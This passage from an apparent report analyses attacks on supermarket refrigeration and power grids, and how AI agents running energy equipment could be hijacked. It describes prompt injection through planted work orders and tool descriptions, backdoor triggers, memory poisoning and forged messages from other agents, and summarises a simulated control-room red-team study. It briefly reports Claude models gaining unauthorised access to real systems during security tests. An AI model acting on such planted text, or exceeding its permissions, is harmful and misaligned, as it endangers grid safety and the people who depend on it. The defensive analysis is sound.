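The attackers used the refrigeration systems' existing functions to start defrost cycles, which warm a unit to melt the ice inside it, and to raise temperature settings. Near Bordeaux, they changed a freezer's setting from −22°C to 150°C, and a technician saw several settings change every second, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *French Supermarket Cyber-Attack Impacts More Refrigeration Controllers*. Some French units caught fire.

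A second wave followed one Sunday night in November. Cybernews' *Refrigerator hacks in Europe* lists hacks in Belgium, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Ireland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Sweden. The Korea Times' *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know* adds Italy and a case in Greece. It also gives company figures, as do The Korea Times' *New cyberattack on supermarket fridges sweeps across Europe* and TechCentral.ie's *European authorities probe ongoing attacks targeting grocery refrigerators*.

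| Country | Reported effects in November | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 23 ICA shops, eight of which discarded food; seven Coop shops | TechCentral.ie, The Korea Times |
| Belgium | 15 Carrefour shops, five Spar shops and a butcher who lost about €15,000 of meat | The Korea Times |
| Ireland | 13 SuperValu shops | The Korea Times |
| Netherlands | At least 17 companies | Cybernews |
| Estonia | A Selver supermarket freezer set to 50°C | Cybernews |
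| Finland | Irregular temperatures at a handful of Kesko shops, cause still under investigation | TechCentral.ie |
| Greece | A butcher's unit set to 150°C, meat unharmed | The Korea Times |

Many of the controllers came from the Danish company Danfoss, and others from Copeland and its Dixell brand. Shops connect them to the internet so that staff can monitor temperatures, which European food rules require, and technicians can fix faults remotely. Danfoss said most of the affected systems were older products that no longer received security updates. The head of the NCSC said the French fridges had been online with default passwords.

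Researchers at the security company Claroty had published flaws in one Danfoss controller in August, but Help Net Security found no confirmation that the October attackers used them. With a default password, the attackers may not have needed those flaws.

Thousands of the controllers' interfaces were still visible online weeks after a public warning. France's cybersecurity agency published an alert on 12 October, and the next day Reuters found at least 4,500 Danfoss interfaces visible online, according to The Korea Times' *Investigators hunt French supermarket fridge hackers, no claim of responsibility* (2026). In the week before 2 November, another count found nearly 5,000. The two counts may have used different methods, and a visible interface is not necessarily vulnerable. The clean-up may have been slow because so many separate owners had to act. ICA said all of its affected shops had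 connected their equipment outside the chain's centrally managed network. If thousands of small sites ran the same energy agent, a flaw in it could go unfixed for just as long.

Nobody has claimed responsibility or demanded a ransom. Nicole Carignan of the security company Darktrace said that the techniques did not require AI and that there is no evidence the attackers used it. Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, said "this wasn't an AI attack". The rapid changes near Bordeaux suggest automation, but an ordinary script can change several settings a second.

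The attacks show that some controllers accept absurd commands, such as setting a freezer to 150°C. A fixed limit inside the device could have blocked that setting, whoever sent it. Defrost commands are harder to block because freezers defrost routinely, so a device would need to limit how long and how often it defrosts. Weaknesses in inverters and vendor clouds raise the same problem for equipment that feeds power into the grid. The accounts mention no AI agent between the attackers and the fridges, so the attacks do not show that an agent can be deceived.

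An agent might also fail to notice such an attack. Claroty's researchers demonstrated in August that a compromised Danfoss controller could stop cooling while reporting false temperatures, according to Infosecurity Magazine. There is no report that the October or November attackers did this. Some managers received alerts in time to save part of their stock. If the readings had been false, neither the managers nor an agent relying on the same controller would have had any warning.

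### How attackers use AI

The only published evidence of AI use in the Polish attacks is a file-destroying script used at the manufacturing company, which CERT Polska believes a language model largely wrote. One clue was the nonsensical comments in the code. The script overwrote scattered pieces of files, apparently to save time, but this took much longer than overwriting them completely would have.

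By autumn 2026, official bodies were describing a much larger role for AI in attacks. An FBI notice in November warned about Artex, an AI-assisted tool for testing a network's defences that criminals and state-backed hackers had adopted. According to Habertürk's *FBI'dan siber saldırı uyarısı*, the FBI found that Artex could shorten the process of choosing a target and gaining privileged access to under three hours. Attackers had used it since at least August against many sectors, including energy.

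On 5 December the FBI said attackers were using AI tools for several stages of an intrusion with limited human involvement. Their targets since at least October had included critical infrastructure, according to Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets*. In August, American agencies had jointly warned about AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure, PC Gamer reported.

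Three hours is much shorter than the 11 days between the intruders' first scan of the private mobile network at the smaller Polish plant and their stopping the turbine, but it covers only gaining privileged access to a computer network. An attacker with that access still has to learn which controller runs the turbine and how to stop it. The specific victims in Habertürk's account are users of office cloud services and a South Korean financial institution, and it describes no physical damage to energy equipment. AI has clearly made break-ins faster, but it is less certain whether it has made manipulating a power plant equally easy.

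In June 2026 the NCSC forecast that by 2028 attackers would probably use AI to exploit known weaknesses in old technology on a large scale across critical infrastructure, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. The fridge attackers exploited old technology on a large scale within months, apparently without AI. Sites with default passwords and unsupported controllers are already easy targets, and AI would let the same number of attackers reach more of them.

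### Has anyone compromised an energy agent?

In all of these cases, attackers either operated the equipment directly or destroyed the computers that connected it to its operators. The investigators' published findings do not mention any AI agent running the equipment, or attackers deceiving one with planted instructions or falsified measurements. Some attackers used AI to help them, which is different from taking control of an AI system that a grid operator or aggregator had put in charge.

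The lack of known attacks on energy agents is only weak evidence that they are secure. Attackers have had few agents to target, since most of the publicised tools in European control rooms only give advice. Attacks also become public late or not at all. The attack on the smaller Polish plant took seven months to become public, and the British generator was too small to be required to report an attack. A compromised agent might also go unnoticed because its owner mistook the result for an ordinary error, as happened at first at the Polish plant.

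The attackers in the Polish incident put a lot of effort into gathering knowledge that a control-room agent would need for its job. They searched e-mails and files for material about SCADA and operational technology upgrades, and they spent a week exploring the smaller plant. They still failed to connect to some of its motor drives, probably because they hadn't prepared fully. An agent in such a plant might have the diagrams, passwords and working connections to the equipment all in one place, so an intruder who took it over could simply ask it which controller stops the turbine.

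## How could an attacker take over or mislead a grid agent?

An attacker could steal an AI agent's credentials, plant instructions in a document it reads, tamper with its model or tools, or send it messages through another agent it trusts. Falsified measurements could also mislead an agent whose software and instructions are intact. None of these attacks is known to have happened to an agent running energy equipment, so the evidence comes from experiments. In a simulated nuclear control room, hostile messages made teams of small language models lose a critical safety function in roughly one session in ten. The strongest models of late 2026 resist planted instructions well, but the published tests involve coding, web browsing and other computer work.

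### Stolen credentials and excessive permissions

The simplest attack bypasses the language model. Suppose an aggregator's agent uses the same digital key to read the charge levels of 5,000 home batteries and to change their output. An intruder who copies that key from a poorly protected server can send commands directly to the batteries, however robust the model is.

An intruder could also steal a control-room operator's password and ask the agent for help. The agent might not refuse even an openly destructive request. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, in coding and computer-use tests without the extra safeguards Anthropic applies in production, this model refused malicious requests less often than the others tested. Harmful grid commands also rarely look malicious. Lowering a power station's output by 250 MW can relieve one overloaded line or overload another,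 depending on the state of the network.

Excessive permissions increase the damage from any compromise. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) lists "excessive agency" among the ten main risks that the security organisation OWASP has identified for language-model software. On a grid, engineers might let an agent that schedules maintenance use the same account as the software that changes relay settings, because that account already exists. Someone who deceived the scheduling agent could then change those settings. An agent can also exceed its authority without an attacker. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems during security tests.

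### Instructions planted in documents

Prompt injection requires only that an attacker can add text to the work orders, alarm notes or manuals that a control-room agent reads. Access to a maintenance contractor's e-mail account might be enough.

Suppose an attacker plants a passage in a contractor's report on a transformer, and the agent reads it while trying to relieve an overloaded line. The passage could affect which tool the agent picks, so that the agent opens a circuit breaker instead of running a simulation. It could affect the values the agent sends, so that a power station raises its output instead of lowering it. It could also affect how the agent interprets results, so that the agent blames the overload reading on a faulty meter. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) describes these three effects for agents in general.

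A planted note can mislead an agent without containing a command. Control-room operators often leave comments on recurring alarms, and an attacker with access to the alarm log could add one describing a particular overload alarm as a known fault. The agent might then give that alarm low priority. A forged vendor bulletin could do more lasting damage. If it recommended new voltage settings for a type of inverter, an agent that maintains those settings might prepare the same change for every inverter of that type.

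### Why language models confuse data with instructions

Databases have a similar problem, known as SQL injection. An attacker types a database command into a form field meant for a name, and the database runs it. Developers can prevent this by sending their own command and the typed text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command.

David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's NCSC in December 2025, that language models have no equivalent separation. A model receives the developer's rules, the operator's request and the contractor's report as a single sequence of tokens (short pieces of text) and repeatedly predicts the next token. Nothing in this process marks some tokens as commands and others as information. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, call the resulting failure "instruction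 boundary collapse".

Developers can train a model to give some instructions more weight than others, or mark outside text so that the model can recognise it. Both methods make an attack less likely to succeed, but the model has only learned a tendency to respect the distinction and may fail to do so when the wording or situation is unfamiliar. Filters that search for suspicious phrases have a similar weakness because an attacker can reword the same request.

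David C compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers language models inherently confusable. An agent's owners should therefore assume that a successful prompt injection lets the attacker do anything the agent's tools can do.

Better separation of instructions from data would not fully solve the problem for grid agents, because some of the outside text they receive is a legitimate instruction. In many office tasks, outside text is only data, so a recruiter's agent never needs to obey a CV. A grid agent may need to act on a work order or on a neighbouring grid operator's request to reduce the flow on a shared line. It has to decide whether the sender has the authority to ask for that action at that moment, which it cannot determine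 from the text alone.

### Tampered models, tools and updates

An attacker who alters the agent's software can keep misleading it without having to get a new message past it each time. One method is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a model learns from corrupted training data and shows only when a particular trigger appears. A grid model with a backdoor might give sound advice in every acceptance test, then recommend the wrong switching plan when a request mentions a certain substation. Testers who did not know the trigger would probably miss the backdoor.

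Tools are an easier target. Agents choose among them partly by reading short descriptions of what each one does, and *SEAL* (2026) lists these descriptions among the places where an attacker can embed instructions. An attacker who compromised a supplier's update server could edit a power-flow simulator's description to tell the agent that no other check is necessary, without changing the simulator's code. Engineers who tested only the simulator's calculations would find nothing wrong.

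An agent that keeps notes between shifts may store a planted instruction and act on it days later, when it is no longer reading the original document. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes how persistent memory can carry compromised information from one session to the next. Operators who delete the forged work order without clearing the agent's memory might therefore leave the attack in place.

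Even a genuine update can make an agent easier to attack. Anthropic found Claude Opus 4.8 somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several agent settings, including against prompt injection, although added safeguards closed the gap in practice. A grid operator that tested one version could not assume that the next would resist the same attacks.

### Messages from another compromised agent

Grid companies may eventually let their agents negotiate with each other. An aggregator's agent might ask a distribution operator's agent how much power the aggregator's car chargers can draw that evening. An attacker who controlled the aggregator's agent could use it to claim falsely that the transmission operator had declared an emergency and needed the local limits lifted. As in a data space, checking the sender's credential would not expose the compromise, because the credential would be genuine.

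The deception can also spread to other agents. The distribution operator's agent might record the false emergency in a shared log, where a planning agent would find it and treat it as confirmed by another agent. Xu and colleagues list the spread of malicious information among the threats to groups of agents, and note that research on such groups is much less developed than research on single models. The intruders at the smaller Polish heat and power plant exploited the same kind of trust between connected sites.

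### An experiment in a simulated control room

The most relevant experiment so far combines several of these routes. In *NRT-Bench*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) built a simulated nuclear power plant and put a team of five language-model agents in charge. The senior reactor operator had final command, two agents ran the reactor and turbine sides of the plant, a fourth could take minor actions in the field, and a safety adviser reviewed the others' decisions. The same language model played all five roles in each run.

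Attackers could contact the team through four channels:

- Outside messages, such as regulatory notices and work requests.
- Messages from someone pretending to be a manager or maintenance worker.
- Supplier material, such as vendor advisories and draft changes to procedures.
- Output from a compromised assistant agent that the team might consult.

The attacker was a language model that could send up to ten messages in a session. After each message, it received a short summary of the effects, including whether a guardrail had blocked the message and how many alarms were active, and used this to choose the next one. Some attacks relied on false authority or urgency, some built trust before making a harmful request, and others tried to extract hidden information.

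Fixed software rules rated every action by its type, the equipment it affected and the state of the plant. They rejected some actions outright, such as disabling a safety system. Others needed approval from a simple program that stood in for a human supervisor.

The experiment's simulator tracks six critical safety functions, including control of the nuclear reaction and removal of heat from the core. An attack succeeds only if the plant loses one of them, which ends the session. The result therefore does not depend on anyone judging whether an agent's answer is unsafe.

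Lee and colleagues replayed the same 149 recorded attacks against four models. They also tested two of those models in 574 sessions each, in which the attacker wrote new messages in response to what the model did.

| Model | Replayed attacks that succeeded | New attacks that succeeded | Most successful strategy in the replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.4% | 23.7% | False authority (22.6%) |
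| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.7% | 37.5% | False authority (16.1%) |
| Gemma 4 26B | 12.1% | Not tested | Urgency (16.7%) |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 11.4% | Not tested | Urgency (16.7%) |

Claude Haiku 4.5 did best on the replayed attacks but worse than GPT-5.4 mini on the new ones. The two sets are not fully comparable, because the researchers filtered the recorded attacks before replaying them. Still, the higher rates from the new attacks are probably the better guide to a determined attack, because a real attacker, unlike a recorded one, can change its approach when a message fails. Most successful attacks needed no more than three messages, so a cap of ten messages gives little protection.

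At least one of the four models failed in 50 of the 149 replayed sessions, but no session caused all four to fail. Lee and colleagues conclude that the models have mostly different weaknesses. Some differences do look large. Gemma failed in 7 of 18 sessions in which the attacker tried to suppress a pressure alarm, while GPT-5.4 mini failed in one.

However, chance could produce much the same overall pattern. If each model failed at random at its own rate, at least one would fail in about 55 sessions, and all four would almost certainly never fail in the same session. Lee and colleagues used a single random seed for each model, so they cannot tell a lasting weakness from an unlucky run. Replaying every attack several times would help distinguish the two.

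A grid operator might want several different models to approve each command. Requiring approval from all four of these models would have blocked every replayed attack. But the recorded attacks did not target a panel, and an attacker who knew about one could look for messages that work on every model in it.

### Why the same guardrails helped one model and not another

The simulated control room has ten optional guardrails. One checks the signatures on incoming messages, another requires two agents to agree on high-impact actions, and a third requires an agent to cite the procedure it is following. Lee and colleagues compared sessions that had all ten guardrails switched on with sessions that had none.

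The largest difference appeared when the plant started in normal operation and the safety adviser was active. The guardrails cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.4 mini from 18.1% to 1.4%, but the rate for Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 33.3% to 43.1%. Across all the conditions tested, the guardrails lowered the rate by 6.9 percentage points for GPT-5.4 mini and raised it by 2.1 points for Claude Haiku 4.5.

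Lee and colleagues suggest that this is because of how the models wrote their messages. The guardrails respond to recognisable structures, such as formal requests for action or citations of procedures. Claude Haiku more often expressed harmful decisions in ordinary prose, which the guardrails did not recognise as actions. In a grid control room, an interface that accepts only structured commands would stop prose from operating a circuit breaker directly, but a persuasive message could still lead another agent or a person to issue the command.

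The safety adviser also contributed to the difference, since a second agent adds little protection if the same message deceives both. The adviser ran on the same model as the rest of its team, and in the logs the Claude Haiku adviser approved many requests based on false claims of authority that the GPT-5.4 mini adviser rejected. With all the guardrails on, adding the adviser reduced the rate of successful attacks on the GPT-5.4 mini team from 20.8% to 1.4%, but increased it on the Claude Haiku team from 33.3% to 43.1%.

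The evidence that guardrails helped GPT-5.4 mini is much stronger than the evidence that they harmed Claude Haiku. Each model was tested in 72 sessions without guardrails and 72 with them. Successful attacks on GPT-5.4 mini fell from 13 to 1 with guardrails on, which is unlikely to be chance. The rise from 24 to 31 on Claude Haiku could easily be chance, so it is safer to conclude that the guardrails failed to help that model than that they made it worse. Either way, a grid operator that replaced its model would need to test its guardrails again.

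### Do the results apply to power grids?

The channels in the experiment have close equivalents on a grid. Control rooms receive requests from neighbouring operators, instructions from managers and bulletins from equipment vendors. An aggregator's agent could play the role of the compromised assistant. False urgency might work especially well, because real grid emergencies leave only minutes to act. An agent with 20 minutes to relieve an overloaded line cannot treat every urgent message as suspicious.

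The percentages do not apply to grids. The plant is an abstract simulator with 14 changing quantities, such as pressure and temperature, and does not reproduce detailed reactor physics. A grid has no comparable short list of safety functions. Opening the wrong line may have no noticeable effect at 3 a.m. but serious consequences at the evening peak. The percentages also cover only sessions that included an attack, so they do not measure how often attacks would occur.

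Other features of the experiment could make its results too pessimistic or too optimistic. The attacker got feedback after every message, whereas an outsider sending forged work orders might never learn what the agent did with them. But the experiment excluded stolen operator credentials and direct access to the control console, both of which would help a real attacker. A program with fixed rules stood in for the human supervisor. An experienced person might notice a strange request that the program would approve, but might also approve it after a long night of routine requests.

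All four models were also small by the standards of late 2026. Larger models might recognise a false claim of authority more often, but nobody has published results for this experiment on the strongest models. The closest evidence comes from general tests of prompt injection.

### How well do the strongest models resist prompt injection?

The security company Gray Swan runs public competitions in which people try to make AI agents follow planted instructions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes one in which 464 participants made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. An attack succeeded only if it caused a harmful action and hid it from the user. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts.

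By July 2026, the best models did considerably better on a related benchmark. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's results. A single attempt against Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. The 15-attempt rate was 16.5% for Muse Spark, the most robust model from another developer, and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in its system card.

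Small rates still matter if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For Opus 5, with p = 0.2% and n = 15, the formula gives 3.0%, above the measured 2.0%. It overstates the risk because attempts always fail in some situations and soon succeed in others. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports figures that show the same effect in an older model, with success rates of 4.7% after one strong attempt and 63% after 100. If the attempts were independent, the rate after 100 would be 99%. A grid agent that reads hundreds of outside documents a day would give an attacker many chances. The attacker could also practise on a copy if the model were publicly available.

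An agent's resistance to attack also depends on how it operates its tools. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model worked through a graphical interface, attackers succeeded within 200 attempts in 78.6% of cases without extra safeguards and in 57.1% with them. This could matter for older control-room software that an agent can only operate through the screen.

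Extra safeguards around the model have since become much more effective. Attacks on a browser agent using Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time without them and 0.5% with them, according to VentureBeat. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks on Opus 5 succeeded across 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software. A grid company that built its own agent on the same model might not have those safeguards.

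These results suggest that hidden instructions in documents are a smaller danger for an agent that uses one of the best models. They are less informative about forged authority. The Gray Swan scenarios cover leaks of private data, destruction of data, system compromise and unintended payments, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). A forged request from a neighbouring grid operator might contain no hidden instruction, only a plausible order from an impostor. Injection tests also don't measure what happens after someone steals the agent's credentials or alters its simulator.

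Many European grid operators may also prefer models that they can run on their own computers, like those that GridCompanion uses. Results for Opus 5 are a poor guide to how such a model would respond to an attack, since *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* found that robustness depended more on a model's family and training than on its general ability. *INFUSE* (2026), which tested 19 models in 41,824 simulated attacks, also found that greater capability did not by itself make a model robust. The models it tested rarely refused a planted instruction explicitly, so an agent that ignored one might not warn the control room of the attempted attack.

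## How does a wrong command become a blackout, damaged equipment or injury?

An attacker who controls or deceives an AI agent can do physical harm only through commands that the agent sends or persuades a control-room operator to send. One wrong command usually does little, because a grid that meets the N-1 criterion can lose any one line or power station and keep running. The command becomes dangerous when it pushes other equipment past the limits at which protection relays disconnect that equipment. Each disconnection puts more strain on the remaining equipment, and the failures spread in a cascade. On 28 April 2025, a cascade blacked out mainland Spain and Portugal within half a minute of the first large disconnection. Investigators found no sign of a cyberattack, but the event shows how little time people would have to correct a bad command.

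### Which commands are dangerous?

- Opening a line moves its power onto neighbouring lines, which may overload.
- Changing a power station's output alters the flow on many lines at once, as well as the grid's frequency.
- Changing voltage settings can push nearby equipment towards its limits, for instance if a power station starts to hold a higher voltage.
- Disabling a protection relay has no visible effect until a fault occurs. The equipment then stays connected to a current or voltage that can destroy it.

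As long as the protective relays work, a bad switching, output or voltage command mostly threatens the electricity supply, because they disconnect equipment before it burns. If an attacker has disabled the relays, the same command can wreck the equipment.

### A cascade on three lines

Suppose three identical lines, each rated at 500 MW, carry power to a city. On a winter evening the city uses 1,200 MW. A local power station produces 300 MW of this, and the lines bring in the other 900 MW.

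| Situation | Flow on each remaining line |
|---|---|
| Power station running, three lines | 300 MW |
| Power station running, two lines | 450 MW |
| Power station off, three lines | 400 MW |
| Power station off, two lines | 600 MW |
| Power station off, one line | 1,200 MW |

While the power station is running, the city can lose any one of its three lines without overloading the other two. If a compromised agent shuts the station down, generators elsewhere supply the missing 300 MW over those lines, which then carry 400 MW each. No line is overloaded, so no overload alarm sounds, but losing any one line would now overload the other two.

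If a line then fails, or the agent opens one, the other two carry 600 MW each, 20% above their rating. They heat up and sag. After perhaps 15 minutes, one touches a tree, and its relay disconnects it. The last line then has to carry all 1,200 MW. Its relay disconnects it in a fraction of a second, and the city loses most of its supply.

The control room had 15 minutes to restart the power station, reclose a line or disconnect some customers, but no time to act after the second line failed. Its regular simulation of failures would have shown the lost margin, unless the agent opened the line before the next run.

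### Two wrong commands in Germany

On 4 November 2006, two commands from a German control room, both honest mistakes, split the European grid into three parts. The *Final Report System Disturbance on 4 November 2006* by UCTE, then the association of transmission system operators, describes how the grid operator E.ON Netz switched off a double 380-kilovolt line so that a ship could pass along the river Ems. Its staff wrongly judged from experience, without a calculation, that the network could still survive another failure.

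The switching added more than 600 MW to a line that connected E.ON Netz with its neighbour, RWE. The relay at RWE's end was set to disconnect the line at 2,100 amperes, and the relay at E.ON's end at 3,000. E.ON's control-room operators did not take the lower setting into account.

Half an hour later the flow had risen further, and RWE asked for urgent action. Again without running a calculation, E.ON's operators joined two conductors inside a substation, which they expected to reduce the current by about 80 amperes. The current rose by 67 amperes instead, and the relay disconnected the line two seconds later. Over the next 15 seconds, lines failed as far away as Croatia and Hungary. The western part of the grid lost about 9,000 MW of imports, and its frequency fell to about 49 Hz. Automatic devices cut off customers to stop the fall, and more than 15 million households lost power.

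An agent that tested each command on a digital twin of the network might have avoided both mistakes, but it could repeat them if the twin were corrupted. E.ON's last command would have looked harmless to anyone asked to approve it, because it was a standard remedy for an overloaded line.

### The Iberian blackout

The cascade in Spain had a different cause. The lines were lightly loaded, and the voltage rose too high.

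Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without delivering any net energy. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Bialek (2026) explains in *Iberian blackout* that a heavily loaded line absorbs reactive power while a lightly loaded one supplies it. Measures that reduce the load on lines therefore tend to raise the voltage.

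Spain got about 70% of its electricity from wind and sun that day. Most of those plants ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was. Conventional power stations were supposed to adjust to the voltage. The transmission system operator, Red Eléctrica, had scheduled ten such stations, but one became unavailable the evening before and the company did not replace it for the middle of the day, according to the Government of Spain (2025).

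Shortly after noon, power began to swing across the grid, first within the Iberian Peninsula and then between it and eastern Europe. Control-room operators followed the agreed protocol by reconnecting ten 400-kilovolt lines, reducing exports to France and switching off some shunt reactors, devices that absorb reactive power. The swings died down, but all three measures raised the voltage. Red Eléctrica also ordered another power station in the south to start, which would have taken an hour and a half.

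The sequence below comes from the official investigators' briefing, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), and from POWER magazine's summary of their full report, *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 | First period of power swings |
| 12:19–12:22 | Second period of power swings |
| 12:32:00–12:32:48 | Large wind and solar plants reduce output by about 500 MW, and the voltage climbs |
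| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with 355 MW of generation behind it |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW of solar generation disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Another 928 MW of wind and solar generation disconnects in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and automatic load disconnection begins |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
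| 12:33:24 | The last link to France stops, and the Iberian grid collapses |

The lost generation came to just over 2.5 gigawatts. Continental Europe holds enough reserves to replace a sudden loss of 3 gigawatts, so a shortage of reserve power does not explain the collapse. The trouble was that every plant that disconnected also stopped absorbing reactive power. For a plant with output P and power factor pf, the amount it absorbs is

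Q = P · tan(arccos pf)

Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, calculate that at a power factor of 0.98, the initial 500 MW reduction removed about 100 megavolt-amperes reactive (MVAr) of absorption. The disconnection near Granada removed another 165 MVAr. The voltage rose further and tripped the relays at the next plants.

The control room's readings gave little warning. Just before the Granada transformer disconnected, the 400 kilovolt grid there was at 417.9 kilovolts, within the normal range, while the voltage on the transformer's other side was relatively higher. Operators also could not see in real time how far generators were falling short on reactive power, according to pv magazine's *Entso-E report finds systemic failures behind 2025 Iberian blackout* (2026). An AI agent relying on the same data would have had the same gaps in its information.

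### It was not a cyberattack

More than 75 people investigated the digital side of the blackout for the Spanish government, covering Red Eléctrica, regional control centres and power plants. They found no evidence that a cyberattack caused it, but did find security weaknesses that someone might exploit in future. The other known technical reports had reached the same conclusion by April 2026, according to apd.cat's *Blackout of 28-A* (2026).

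The blackout shows that a series of reasonable commands can leave a grid close to collapse, but it is not evidence of how easily an attacker could break in. A compromised agent could issue similar commands and give a plausible reason, such as damping a power swing, so the people reviewing them might see nothing wrong. To cause a blackout this way, the attacker would need to know that the grid was already short of voltage control.

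### How long do people have to react?

Spain and Portugal fell out of step with the rest of Europe's grid 22 seconds after the disconnection near Granada. At 12:32, about 42% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was still switched off and could have absorbed reactive power. But operators had to switch the reactors on manually, and they ran out of time. The expert panel judged manual voltage control too slow for the final 38 seconds.

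A control-room operator could not have read, checked and approved an agent's proposal in that time either. Human approval can prevent a cascade only if the operator blocks the commands that use up the safety margin, which in Spain meant acting before 12:32.

Faster automation would help in some cases. Albustami and Taha simulated 60 events on standard test networks that threatened to push plants past their voltage limits. Fast automatic adjustments could prevent further disconnections in 34 of them, at least for the first second. In most of the others, the voltage jumped past a relay's limit before any device could respond, so neither a person nor an agent could have corrected the command after sending it.

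### Getting the power back

After a total blackout, most power stations need outside electricity to start. Grid operators bring it in from a neighbouring country or use power stations that can start on their own, which is called a black start. They then reconnect lines, generators and customers in small steps, balancing supply and demand at each one.

The first line from France to Spain was back in service at 12:44, 11 minutes after the collapse, according to ENTSO-E (2025). Attempts to restart the grid from local power stations failed in several Spanish regions, including Galicia and Andalusia. Portugal's two black-start stations succeeded only at 16:11 and 17:26, after earlier failures. Portugal's transmission grid was fully restored at 00:22 the next day, and Spain's at about 04:00. By 07:00, 99.95% of Spanish demand had been restored, according to Red Eléctrica (2025).

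### Damaged equipment

Spain and Portugal could recover within a day because most of their equipment still worked. UCTE found that the quick separation of the grid in 2006 had prevented mechanical damage. If an attack destroyed generators or transformers, operators could not restore power by switching that equipment back on.

The best-known demonstration is the Aurora test, which researchers ran at the Idaho National Laboratory in the United States in March 2007. A generator has to turn in step with the grid. If a circuit breaker disconnects it, it drifts out of step, and the voltage across the open breaker becomes

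ΔV = 2V · sin(δ/2)

where V is the normal voltage and δ is the angle by which the generator is ahead or behind. At 180 degrees the difference is twice the normal voltage. If the breaker closes at that moment, the grid wrenches the heavy rotor back into step.

The researchers did this several times on purpose, and the mechanical stress ruined the machine, according to the American electricity research institute EPRI. Control Global's *Aurora is real and still not being addressed* reports that the coupling between the 3.8 megavolt-ampere generator and its diesel engine broke, the engine seized and the unit was fit only for scrap.

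A large power station's generator can be more than a hundred times as powerful as the one tested, and the test does not show that the larger machine would break in the same way. People familiar with the experiment told CNN in 2007 that it could. It is also unclear how much ordinary protection would help. Control Global's *Misconceptions about Aurora* states that the test generator's usual protection was switched on, including the relay that should prevent a breaker from closing out of step. Both Control Global articles argue for stricter rules, so an independent account of the protection settings would be more convincing.

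An agent that can open and close a generator's breaker has the basic means to try to damage the generator. A local device that enforces a delay before the breaker can close again would make this much harder, no matter who sent the command.

Large transformers are probably the hardest equipment to replace. Manufacturers build them to order because voltage, size and connections differ from site to site. Few factories can make the largest ones, which weigh hundreds of tonnes and may need special rail wagons or ships. Delivery often takes more than a year. A grid operator with a compatible spare can recover much sooner, but the spares might run out if several transformers failed at once. Too much current overheats the insulation around a transformer's windings, and too high a voltage can break through it. Relays normally disconnect a transformer long before it fails, so an attacker would usually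 have to disable the relays first.

### Harm to people

The Iberian blackout stopped trains and disabled traffic lights, cash machines, phones and internet connections, according to Carbon Brief's *What we do* (2025). Officials counted eight deaths, seven in Spain and one in Portugal. Four resulted from people using other sources of light, heat or power, which can cause fires and carbon monoxide poisoning.

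The full death toll may be much higher. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) estimates that Spain had 167 more deaths than expected from past data on the day of the blackout and the two days after it, with a likely range of 28 to 300. Women aged 85 and over accounted for more than half of these deaths. The researchers suggest that the blackout disrupted home nursing, care homes and outpatient treatment. Some people also depend on electrical medical devices at home. Portugal had no clear increase.

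The blackout probably caused deaths beyond the official count, but the number is uncertain. In *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025) estimated 147 extra deaths in Spain over the same three days, but their range of −35 to 330 includes zero. They note that increases of this size also occur in ordinary years. Konstantinoudis and Riou found no clear excess over the whole week, perhaps because some very frail people died a few days earlier than they otherwise would have.

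The weather was mild on the day of the Iberian blackout. During the August 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States, accidental deaths rose by about 122% and other deaths by about 25%, a much larger measured effect than in the Iberian blackout. A winter blackout in northern Europe could be worse than the Iberian one, since most heating systems need electricity for their pumps and controls. The two Polish heat and power plants were attacked in winter weather.

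A wrong command can also injure someone directly, for example by switching on a line while a crew is repairing it. Crews protect themselves by padlocking the switches open, so that an agent's command cannot close them, and by connecting the line to earth.

### What limits the damage?

How much of this an attacker could achieve depends on which safeguards the agent can reach. The last column of the table is an inference from how these systems usually work, and a company may have given its agent wider or narrower permissions.

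| Safeguard | What it does | Could an agent reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Spare line capacity | Lets the grid survive the loss of one element | Yes, by switching lines or changing generation |
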